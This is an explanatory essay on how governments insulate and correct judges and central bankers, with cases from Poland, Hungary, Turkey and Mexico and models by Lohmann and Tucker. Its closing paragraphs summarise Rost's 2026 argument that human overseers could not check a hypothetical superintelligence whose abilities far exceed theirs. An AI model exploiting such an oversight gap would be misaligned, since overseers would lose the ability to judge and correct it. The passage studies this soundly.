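In 2015 the Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, Poland's lower house. That was enough to pass laws but far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. The party first targeted the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that could strike down its laws. President Andrzej Duda, the party's ally, refused to swear in three judges whom the previous Sejm had lawfully elected, and swore in others instead. The government also refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings. By the end of 2016 a judge chosen by the party was president of the Tribunal.

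With the Tribunal no longer an obstacle, ordinary laws could change the other courts. Judges chose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Poland's judges, until politicians took over that role in 2017–18, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). Another law, in effect from July 2018, lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 and let the president decide who could stay longer. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's head, Małgorzata Gersdorf. The constitution guaranteed her a six-year term, and she kept coming to work.

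The European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice and asked for an interim order, which applies until the final judgment. In October 2018 the Court ordered Poland to return the judges to their posts and to stop replacing them. Poland complied, and parliament soon changed the law. In its final judgment, in June 2019, the Court ruled that the law had violated the principle that governments may not remove judges without good reason.

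The Court acted at about the same speed in both cases, a little over four months after most of the Hungarian judges had left and three and a half months after the Polish law took effect. The Polish judges did better because the order covered their actual posts and barred the government from filling them. Earlier in 2018, the Court had also ruled in a Portuguese case that EU law requires member states to keep their courts independent, so it no longer had to treat the problem as age discrimination.

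EU pressure achieved less on the rest of the programme. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a new chamber that disciplined judges, and parliament abolished the chamber the next year. But the remade judicial council went on nominating judges.

Law and Justice argued that the courts were slow and that Polish judges were a closed caste that chose its own members and had never faced a proper reckoning after communism. The complaint about self-selection was fair, but the party's remedy gave the choice to another small group, its own members of parliament. The average case also took longer in 2019 than in 2015. The Supreme Court law fits the party's argument especially badly, because if older judges were the problem, the president did not need the power to keep the ones he preferred.

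### Turkey's three governors

Turkish law used to give the central bank's governor a five-year term and allow dismissal only on narrow grounds. In 2017, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional changes that concentrated executive power in the president. The next year, a decree adapting other laws to the new system removed the governor's fixed term. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then dismissed three governors in under two years.

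| Governor | Dismissed | Interest rate at the time | Latest annual inflation | Lira per US dollar | What the successor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24% | 15.7% | 5.6 | Cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020 |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25% | 11.9% | 8.5 | Raised it to 19% by March 2021 |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19% | 15.6% | 7.2 | Cut it to 14% by December 2021 |

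Erdoğan maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. He said Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut rates. He dismissed Ağbal two days after a rate rise, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. A dollar cost about 13 lira by the end of 2021. Inflation reached 36 per cent that December and 85 per cent in October 2022.

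The dismissals were not the only cause of Turkey's inflation. The lira had already collapsed once, in 2018, and Turkish companies owed large sums in foreign currency. Turkey also imports most of its oil and gas, so soaring energy prices hurt it badly in 2022. But annual inflation jumped from 21 to 36 per cent in December 2021 alone, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Brazil, by comparison, gave its central bank's leaders fixed terms in February 2021. The bank raised its rate from 2 to 13.75 per cent, and inflation peaked at about 12 per cent. Brazil had less foreign debt, so the governors' security cannot explain the whole difference.

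When Erdoğan dismissed Uysal, he appointed a more conventional governor, and the lira recovered for four months. The power to dismiss governors therefore also let him correct a mistake, but nobody could rely on the correction lasting.

Erdoğan argues that he should control the economy because voters hold the president responsible for it. Voters re-elected him in May 2023. He then appointed officials who raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent by March 2024, which amounted to abandoning his policy of low interest rates. Inflation was still about 31 per cent at the end of 2025. The Constitutional Court annulled part of the 2018 decree in 2024, long after the three governors had left office.

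### Mexico's elected judges

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador accused Mexico's judges, who had blocked several of his laws, of corruption, nepotism and serving the rich. In September 2024 his party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would replace every federal judge, in two stages. Lower-court judges would serve nine years and could seek re-election. The amendment needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures. It passed the Senate by 86 votes to 41 after an opposition senator changed sides.

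Judges and court staff went on strike, and lower courts issued orders that the government ignored. In November the Supreme Court considered striking down part of the amendment. This required the votes of eight of its eleven justices, and only seven were in favour.

About 13 per cent of voters took part in the first election, on 1 June 2025, compared with about 61 per cent in the presidential election a year earlier. Voters had to choose among thousands of mostly unknown candidates. Leaflets telling people whom to choose circulated widely and named all nine winning Supreme Court candidates. The electoral tribunal upheld the result.

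The president of the Supreme Court, Hugo Aguilar Ortiz, announced that the judiciary's own disciplinary tribunal had rated 762 of the 851 new elected federal judges favourably. But according to La Razón's *Evalúan como favorable la labor de 89.5% de nuevos juzgadores* (2026), he did not give the detailed criteria, and the court has suspended publication of its statistics while it changes how it collects them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether there is a backlog. Aguilar Ortiz says there is none (N+, *Hugo Aguilar Ortiz Encabeza Informe por Primer Año*), while the retired justice José Ramón Cossío puts it at 60 per cent (Uno TV, *Observatorio de la Justicia*).

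The most credible criticism came from within Morena. Javier Corral, who chairs the Senate's justice committee, said the country had lost almost 60 per cent of the local judges trained to apply a new national code of civil and family procedure because of the election. Crónica's *Reforma judicial costó la pérdida de 60% de jueces capacitados* (2026) reports that Congress may postpone the code again, partly for this reason.

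Retired justices also complain that the new Supreme Court favours the former president's views. Expansión Política's *No se va a la Corte a aprender Derecho* (2026) counts at least seven Morena-backed legal changes that the court has upheld. This is weak evidence of bias by itself, because the laws may have been valid and the retired justices belonged to the system the amendment abolished.

Nepotism was a problem. A 2017 study by a member of the judges' governing council found that about 500 federal judges had relatives working in the courts. But Congress could have banned such appointments without dismissing the judges who had no relatives there. Turnout in the judicial election was 13 per cent, so voters also have little control over the new judges. The prospect of re-election gives judges an incentive to please whoever can keep them in office, as researchers have found in American states.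 Congress has postponed the next judicial election from 2027 to 2028.

### The majorities and the outsiders

| Country | Who lost protection | What the government needed | Main resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | About 274 judges and the head of the Supreme Court | Two-thirds of parliament | Court rulings, too late to restore most senior posts |
| Poland | Constitutional Tribunal, judicial council and Supreme Court judges | Ordinary laws and a friendly president | Interim order that restored the Supreme Court judges |
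| Turkey | Three central bank governors | A decree, after a referendum | Investors, who sold the lira |
| Mexico | All federal judges | Two-thirds of Congress and most state legislatures | Supreme Court, one vote short |

Requiring a supermajority to amend the constitution protected judges less than it appears to. Coalitions with slightly more than half the vote won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament and Mexico's lower house, because the electoral rules favoured the largest group. Poland's constitution did not change, but the government had taken control of the court that could enforce it. A court can also withdraw a protection itself, as the US Supreme Court did in *Slaughter*.

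The EU was the only outside body that got a government to change course during the dispute. It could issue binding orders and impose fines, and it withheld large sums from Hungary and Poland. Turkey and Mexico were not subject to any comparable outside body. The European Court of Human Rights can hear cases against Turkey, but these take years, as Baka's did.

### Undoing a broken protection

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 per cent of the vote and 71 per cent of the seats in Hungary's April 2026 election, according to New England Public Media's *Major political transformation is underway in Hungary after Victor Orban was ousted* (2026). Magyar asked Tamás Sulyok, the head of state and an Orbán appointee, to resign. When he refused, parliament amended the constitution to end his term. In August it elected András Baka, the judge Orbán had removed, to replace Sulyok.

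The draft amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, low enough to remove the court's president, Péter Polt. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares this with the 2011 law that forced judges out at 62, and objects that the government gave the public only five days to comment. It also points out that parliament could have impeached Sulyok. But the Constitutional Court, under Polt, would have conducted the case. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* argues that Hungary's return to democracy remains in danger as long as Orbán's loyalists hold constitutional offices. Jaraczewski's *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) calls the removals "perilous but necessary".

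The argument for necessity is stronger in Sulyok's case than for the age limit, because he held a political office and could delay the new government's laws. In 2012 the Constitutional Court condemned this kind of age limit, one that takes effect at once and removes a particular judge. If such a limit is acceptable when the right party imposes it, the next party with two-thirds of the seats can make the same claim. Baka himself told parliament that political change should not come through "revenge", according to AP (2026).

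Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 with a majority in the Sejm but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. About 3,000 judges owed their posts to the remade judicial council. The European Court of Human Rights and Poland's Supreme Court had both found that the council was not independent, so people who lost a case before one of these judges could argue that a proper court had not heard it. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned Poland in October 2024 against cancelling all the appointments at once without assessing the judges individually or in groups.

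A bill that the Sejm passed by 231 votes to 200 on 22 October 2026 would strip the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026 of their legal force. The posts would become vacant and be filled through new competitions. TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek* explains that judges who had held another judicial post would return to it, though they could keep working in their current court until the new competition. People could ask to reopen past cases only in limited circumstances.

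President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had supported, vetoed the bill on 30 November. He argued that the constitution makes judges irremovable and that an ordinary law cannot undo their appointments collectively. The Court of Justice had relied on the same principle against his political allies in 2019. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, answered that people have a right to an impartial court and that the state must pay compensation when the disputed Supreme Court judges hear cases.

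Both have a point. It is odd to use judges' protection from politicians to preserve the results of a political takeover. Yet many of the 3,000 may be competent judges who applied through the only council available. A law that vacates all their posts also gives the next majority a precedent for vacating their successors' posts. Individual reviews would be fairer, but reviewing thousands of judges would take years, and in the meantime they would keep deciding cases that the losing parties could challenge.

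The coalition has made one repair without the president's signature. Nawrocki had vetoed a bill to change how the judicial council is chosen, so in May 2026 the Sejm elected the council's 15 judges under the old rules. This time assemblies of judges voted on the candidates first, and the governing parties nominated 13 of the 15 from among those the judges had backed. The law does not require the Sejm to consult judges, so a future majority could stop doing so.

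At the time of his veto, Nawrocki also appointed more of the disputed judges to important positions on the Supreme Court, according to OKO.press's *Nawrocki chroni neo-sędziów i domyka kontrolę nad SN* (2026). Żurek says he has a "plan B" but will not describe it until he starts carrying it out.

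## Which designs allow correction without inviting interference?

Poland's justice minister and its president disagree about whether vacating thousands of judges' posts would repair the courts or attack them a second time. Any power that lets a good government correct insulated officials is also available to a bad one. Lawmakers can make such a power difficult to use, slow to take effect or narrow in scope, but each choice has a drawback.

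### A price on overruling the banker

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts from Rogoff's conservative central banker, who keeps average inflation low but does too little when a large shock hits the economy. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker, but only by accepting a penalty.

In the example used for Rogoff's banker, society gives output a weight of 0.5 relative to inflation, the banker gives it 0.1, and people expect inflation of 2.4 per cent. If the government shares society's preferences, it would like 3.5 per cent inflation in a year without a shock, because wages are already fixed. An override in such a year would reduce society's loss by 1.7 units. In a crisis that would cut output by 6 per cent, an override would reduce the loss by 9.5 units. An override cost between 1.7 and 9.5 units stops ministers from overriding the bank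 in calm years but still lets them act in a crisis. The table sets the cost at 5.

| Shock to output | Inflation the banker prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Gain from an override | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1.7 | 2.4% |
| −3% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 4.8 | 2.7% |
| −6% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 9.5 | 3.6% |
| +6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.2 | 1.9% |

After the worst shock the banker raises inflation to 3.6 per cent, although he would prefer 2.9. At 3.6 the government would gain exactly 5 units by overruling him, which is not enough to make it worthwhile. Society gets about half the benefit of a full override without one taking place. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) describes the same result, in which the banker gives way just far enough to keep his job and his authority.

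Ministers' powers to direct central banks in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand may therefore have had some effect even though nobody has used them. Morris reports that Paul Keating, a former Australian prime minister, once threatened to use Australia's power to make the bank raise interest rates, and that Keating considers the threat effective. The evidence is Keating's own account, and he wanted less inflation, whereas politicians in the model want more. The powers may also have gone unused because ministers were content with their central banks.

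The example holds expected inflation at 2.4 per cent, but people who foresee overrides will change their expectations. If an override costs 5 and shocks are the size assumed for Rogoff's banker, the banker has to give way in about one year in 17, and average inflation rises by only about 0.01 points. If it costs 1, he has to give way in most ordinary years, and average inflation rises to about 2.9 per cent. If overrides cost nothing, average inflation returns to 4 per cent, as if the bank had no independence.

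The model also assumes a well-meaning government. Suppose that before an election ministers care as much about output as about inflation. They would then value an override in a calm year at 6.5 units, so a cost of 5 would not stop them. A cost of 7 would, but then a well-meaning government could not force the banker to act unless a shock cut output by more than 4.5 per cent.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, add that no real government can choose the banker's preferences and the cost of an override as precisely as the government in Lohmann's model does. A law also cannot define the emergencies in advance. People will disagree about what counts as Britain's "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government can exploit that disagreement.

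Mihov and Sibert propose relying on a committee instead. In their model, two members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some members always vote for zero inflation, while others are tempted to raise output, and the public cannot tell them apart. A newcomer of the tempted kind will usually vote for zero inflation to build a reputation, but will stop doing so when a shock is large enough. Inflation then stays low in normal times and policy still responds to emergencies, without ministers being involved. The result depends on a specific rule for how the two members compromise when they disagree, which Mihov and Sibert admit is ad hoc. The design also would not correct a committee whose members all believe the same wrong theory, as many Federal Reserve officials did in 1930.

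### Where the price comes from

A legislature that creates a central bank by statute can abolish it by statute, so something other than the law must deter interference. Lohmann later argued that deterrence requires somebody to be watching. Voters may punish a government that dismisses a governor, workers may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad, as they did in Turkey. Dismissing a governor is front-page news, so it is harder for a minister to explain away as a misunderstanding than a broken promise.

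Voters notice a dismissal but seldom know whether there was a good reason for it, so they may punish a justified correction as harshly as an abuse. Specialists can tell the two apart, but there are too few to threaten a government at an election. The Bundesbank regularly missed its announced targets for the money supply, but it explained why to an informed group of economists, banks and unions, and its reputation did not suffer.

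If ministers must publish any override of the central bank alongside the bank's objections, specialists can judge the reasons, and their verdict may reach voters. But ministers can then no longer act quietly, and a public dispute during a crisis may frighten investors when the government most needs their confidence.

Lohmann also borrows a German engineering term, *Sollbruchstelle*, for a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. Germany reorganised its central banking system in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy. The regional governments appointed most members of the central bank's council and resisted losing that power, so the federal government got most of what it wanted only after delay and political bargaining. The gold standard had no such weak point, and countries that left it suffered much more. Lohmann argues that copying the Bundesbank's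 statute would not reproduce its success, because the copy would not include Germany's regional governments and attentive public.

Her explanation fits the cases well but is hard to test. If an audience punishes a government for a breach, the punishment counts as a cost, and if it does not, the breach counts as excused. To predict anything with the theory, researchers would have to identify the audience and its likely reaction before the government acted.

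### Letting politicians choose the target

A government can set the central bank's goal and let the bank choose how to meet it, rather than overruling individual decisions. The bank then has instrument independence but not goal independence. Debelle and Fischer favour this arrangement. They thought the Federal Reserve was more accountable and the Bundesbank had the clearer mandate, and that each should become more like the other.

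Under this design the bank has to pursue even a bad target faithfully. If ministers raised the target from 2 to 3 per cent just after workers had signed contracts that assumed 2.4, Rogoff's banker would produce 3.3 per cent inflation by following instructions. The government would get its surprise inflation without overruling the bank. The timing of changes to the target therefore matters as much as who makes them. Canada's government and central bank renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years, which gives people time to adjust, while Britain's chancellor restates the target at least once a year.

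The US Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, but has not set a numerical target for either. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2 per cent inflation target in 2012. Paul Tucker, writing for the Cato Institute, thinks it should have consulted the public instead of discussing the choice with members of Congress behind the scenes.

### Single terms for judges

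A government cannot give a court a numerical target, so designs for judges mostly concern how long they serve. Germany's Constitutional Court has 16 judges, who serve a single term of 12 years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first. Some could be re-elected until a reform in 1970. Now, like members of the ECB's Executive Board, none can seek reappointment.

Germany's system loses experienced judges, and some leave young enough to be thinking about their next job while still deciding cases. Each house of parliament chooses half the judges by a two-thirds majority, which encourages moderate choices but lets a minority block appointments. In July 2025 the Bundestag, the lower house, called off a vote on three seats because many Christian Democrats would not support a Social Democratic nominee, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. She withdrew, and the house filled the seats in September.

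In December 2024, with Hungary and Poland in mind, Germany moved the 12-year term, the age limit and the ban on re-election for Constitutional Court judges from ordinary law into the constitution. It left the two-thirds rule for choosing those judges in ordinary law, so a simple majority could still repeal it.

Calabresi and Lindgren's proposal for the US Supreme Court would give each justice an 18-year term. With nine seats, one would fall vacant every two years, and each president would fill two in a four-year term.

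Adam Chilton, Daniel Epps, Kyle Rozema and Maya Sen simulated the effect of term limits in *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (2021). They estimated that the Court had been extremely unbalanced, in a liberal or conservative direction, about 60 per cent of the time since Roosevelt's plan to add justices failed in 1937. The main term-limit proposals would have cut that time by almost half. The simulation relies on assumptions about how presidents and senators would behave under the new rules, and they might behave differently. In 2016 the Senate refused for almost ten months to consider Barack Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland. With a vacancy every two years, an opposition majority in the Senate would have regular opportunities to do the same.

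The Court would also follow presidential elections more closely. A party would need to win three in a row to appoint a majority, so voters could not remake the Court in a single election. But because its members would always reflect the last 18 years of elections, the Court would give less protection to a minority that had been unpopular throughout that period.

The main constitutional obstacle to term limits for justices is the promise that judges hold office "during good behaviour". Calabresi and Lindgren wanted an amendment because they doubted that a statute could impose the limit. Others propose that Congress move justices to lower courts after 18 years but let them keep their title and salary. Opponents answer that the Constitution mentions judges of the Supreme Court separately, so moving a justice would remove her from that office without an impeachment. Pauline Newman makes a similar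 complaint about being denied cases. The justices would also have to rule on a statute that shortened their own service. If the statute applied only to future justices, it might take decades to establish regular appointments every two years.

### Age limits and discipline by colleagues

Every American state except Rhode Island gives the judges of its highest court a fixed term or an age limit. An age limit removes a failing judge without anyone having to prove or announce that she is failing. It also removes capable judges of the same age. A government that can change the limit quickly can use it to choose which judges to remove, as the governments of Hungary and Poland did.

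Britain avoided that problem when it lowered the retirement age for senior judges from 75 to 70. The 1993 act exempted judges already in office when it took effect in 1995, so ministers could not use it to create vacancies or remove particular judges. The exemption also delayed the act's full effect by many years. Parliament raised the age back to 75 in 2022, partly because the courts were short of judges.

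Peer discipline can deal with one judge at a time, but colleagues may protect one another or use the process to settle personal quarrels. California created a commission in 1960 to investigate complaints against judges, and since 1995 it has had six public members, three judges and two lawyers. The commission can remove a judge, and the state's Supreme Court can review the decision. The public members make it harder for judges to shield a friend. But politicians appoint those members, so a governor and legislative leaders from the same party could in time choose a majority of the commission.

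### Tucker's principles

All these designs assume that the task belongs with insulated officials. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, asks legislators to decide whether it does before anything else. He argues that the need for a promise people can believe justifies insulation. Expertise alone does not, because a body of experts could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister.

He sets three conditions for delegating a task to an agency insulated from both the executive and the legislature. The public must broadly agree on the purpose, politicians must have trouble keeping their promises about it, and the agency must not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and loses. Environmental policy fails the first condition because people disagree too much about its aims. Taxes and social security fail the third.

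If a task passes, Tucker has requirements for how to delegate it.

| Requirement | Reason | Where he finds a shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| A clear objective that outsiders can check | Politicians cannot change policy simply by appointing new people | US regulators of broadcasting, securities and energy |
| Decisions by a committee, one vote each | Members stop one another from pursuing private aims | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with a single director |
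| Published principles for using discretion | People can see whether similar cases get similar treatment | Central banks' emergency lending before the 2008 crisis |
| A separate committee for each task | Officials do not neglect the less visible task | The Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan |
| Consultation before using powers in unforeseen ways | Elected politicians take responsibility for the extension | The European Central Bank |

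Tucker's essay *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, in The Regulatory Review, explains why he is so strict. Voters can dismiss a government that fails and keep their faith in the system, but they cannot vote out unelected officials, so their failures may damage trust in the whole system of government.

Tucker's comparison of central banks with courts and the armed forces helps explain why the same method of correction does not suit all of them. A regulator can consult the public before it makes a rule, and the legislature can require it to explain the rule afterwards. A judge develops the law one case at a time and cannot consult the public about precedents or be required to explain them to the legislature. Tucker therefore thinks judges should not set broad policy, and he criticizes American courts for changing the aims of competition law a few decades ago without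 any decision by Congress.

Like judges, central bankers should accept criticism and not discuss in advance how they will decide. Unlike judges, they may advise the government privately on policies that affect the stability of money. But they usually cannot be dismissed for giving unwelcome advice, as a general can, so Tucker wants them to stop pressing once they have made their point.

Tucker denies that an independent central bank is a fourth branch of government, because it exists at the pleasure of the elected legislature, which can rewrite or withdraw its mandate. That describes Britain and New Zealand well but fits the euro area badly, because the European Central Bank's mandate is in a treaty. By Tucker's reasoning, the European Central Bank, which is perhaps the most protected central bank, has the weakest claim to be a servant of an elected assembly.

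### Critics who think the protection is too strong

Morris objects that some countries have made a particular economic policy almost as hard to change as a constitutional right. A bill of rights also takes decisions away from the majority, but to protect people too weak to protect themselves. She thinks an independent central bank mainly protects lenders and investors, who already have influence, and that it should therefore meet a harder test. Her comparison is useful, but it understates how many poorer people also lose when prices rise faster than wages.

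John Cochrane, who argued for a narrower Federal Reserve in Chicago Booth Review, has different politics from Morris but agrees that elected representatives must eventually be able to correct central bankers who "run amok". He points out that people call the same thing political pressure or democratic accountability depending on whether their party is in power. Morris would let ministers overrule the bank, while Cochrane would take away some of its tools. Cochrane's approach gives ministers fewer occasions to interfere, but it relies on Congress to act quickly when an emergency requires a tool the bank no longer has.

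Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence might no longer be justified in its current form, because the main danger had become too little inflation. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to cut interest rates as far as the economy needed after 2008, since savers vote in large numbers. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 greatly weakened Summers's premise. His case for change looked out of date within five years, which illustrates the risk of redesigning an institution around the latest problem.

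### What the overseer must be able to do

Correction requires someone who can observe what the insulated official does, judge whether it is wrong, and take the power back or change its terms. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, stresses that when legislators create an agency they should plan how they will monitor it, and that they should object publicly and explicitly if they think it is failing. Tucker is especially critical of bank supervision. Supervisors insist they cannot publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators learn of a mistake only after a bank has collapsed.

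Overseers can do little with what they observe if they cannot interpret it. Tucker therefore proposes that legislators should be able to explain to voters what they have delegated. He thinks they could explain why low inflation is good, but not the "equilibrium real interest rate", an estimate that most formulas for setting interest rates require. A published inflation target passes this test, but a formula written into law probably fails it, even if the formula would bind the bank more tightly.

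Courts and universities are harder to evaluate than central banks, but their overseers can assess honesty, effort and capacity much more reliably than the quality of a ruling or a theory. That is a good reason to let a disciplinary body act on dishonesty, neglect and incapacity, and to leave bad rulings and theories to appeals, new legislation and published criticism.

The power to revoke autonomy has to exist before the crisis, as Stresemann's difficulty with the Reichsbank showed. It also does little good if the overseer shares the agent's mistake.

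Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, follows this reasoning to an extreme case. He argues that theories of government tacitly assume that an institution's overseers can roughly match its understanding. He tests institutions on legitimacy, accountability, whether others can correct them, whether people can contest their power, whether they keep to a limited scope, and whether the wider system would survive their failure. Starting with existing institutions, he finds that legislators can hold a central bank to account because their own economists can check its results, question its reasons and help them decide whether to replace its leaders. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work.

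Rost then considers a hypothetical artificial superintelligence with a limited role in government, and finds structural failures on four of the six tests. He thinks better institutions might deal with two of them, the tendency of its role to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, legitimacy and people's ability to contest its power, would in his view need new theory. Several checks would fail together because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves. This is one author's conceptual argument. Rost answers the charge that his tests guarantee this outcome by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on them. That defends the tests, but much of his conclusion follows from his definition of the superintelligence as a system whose abilities far exceed its overseers'.
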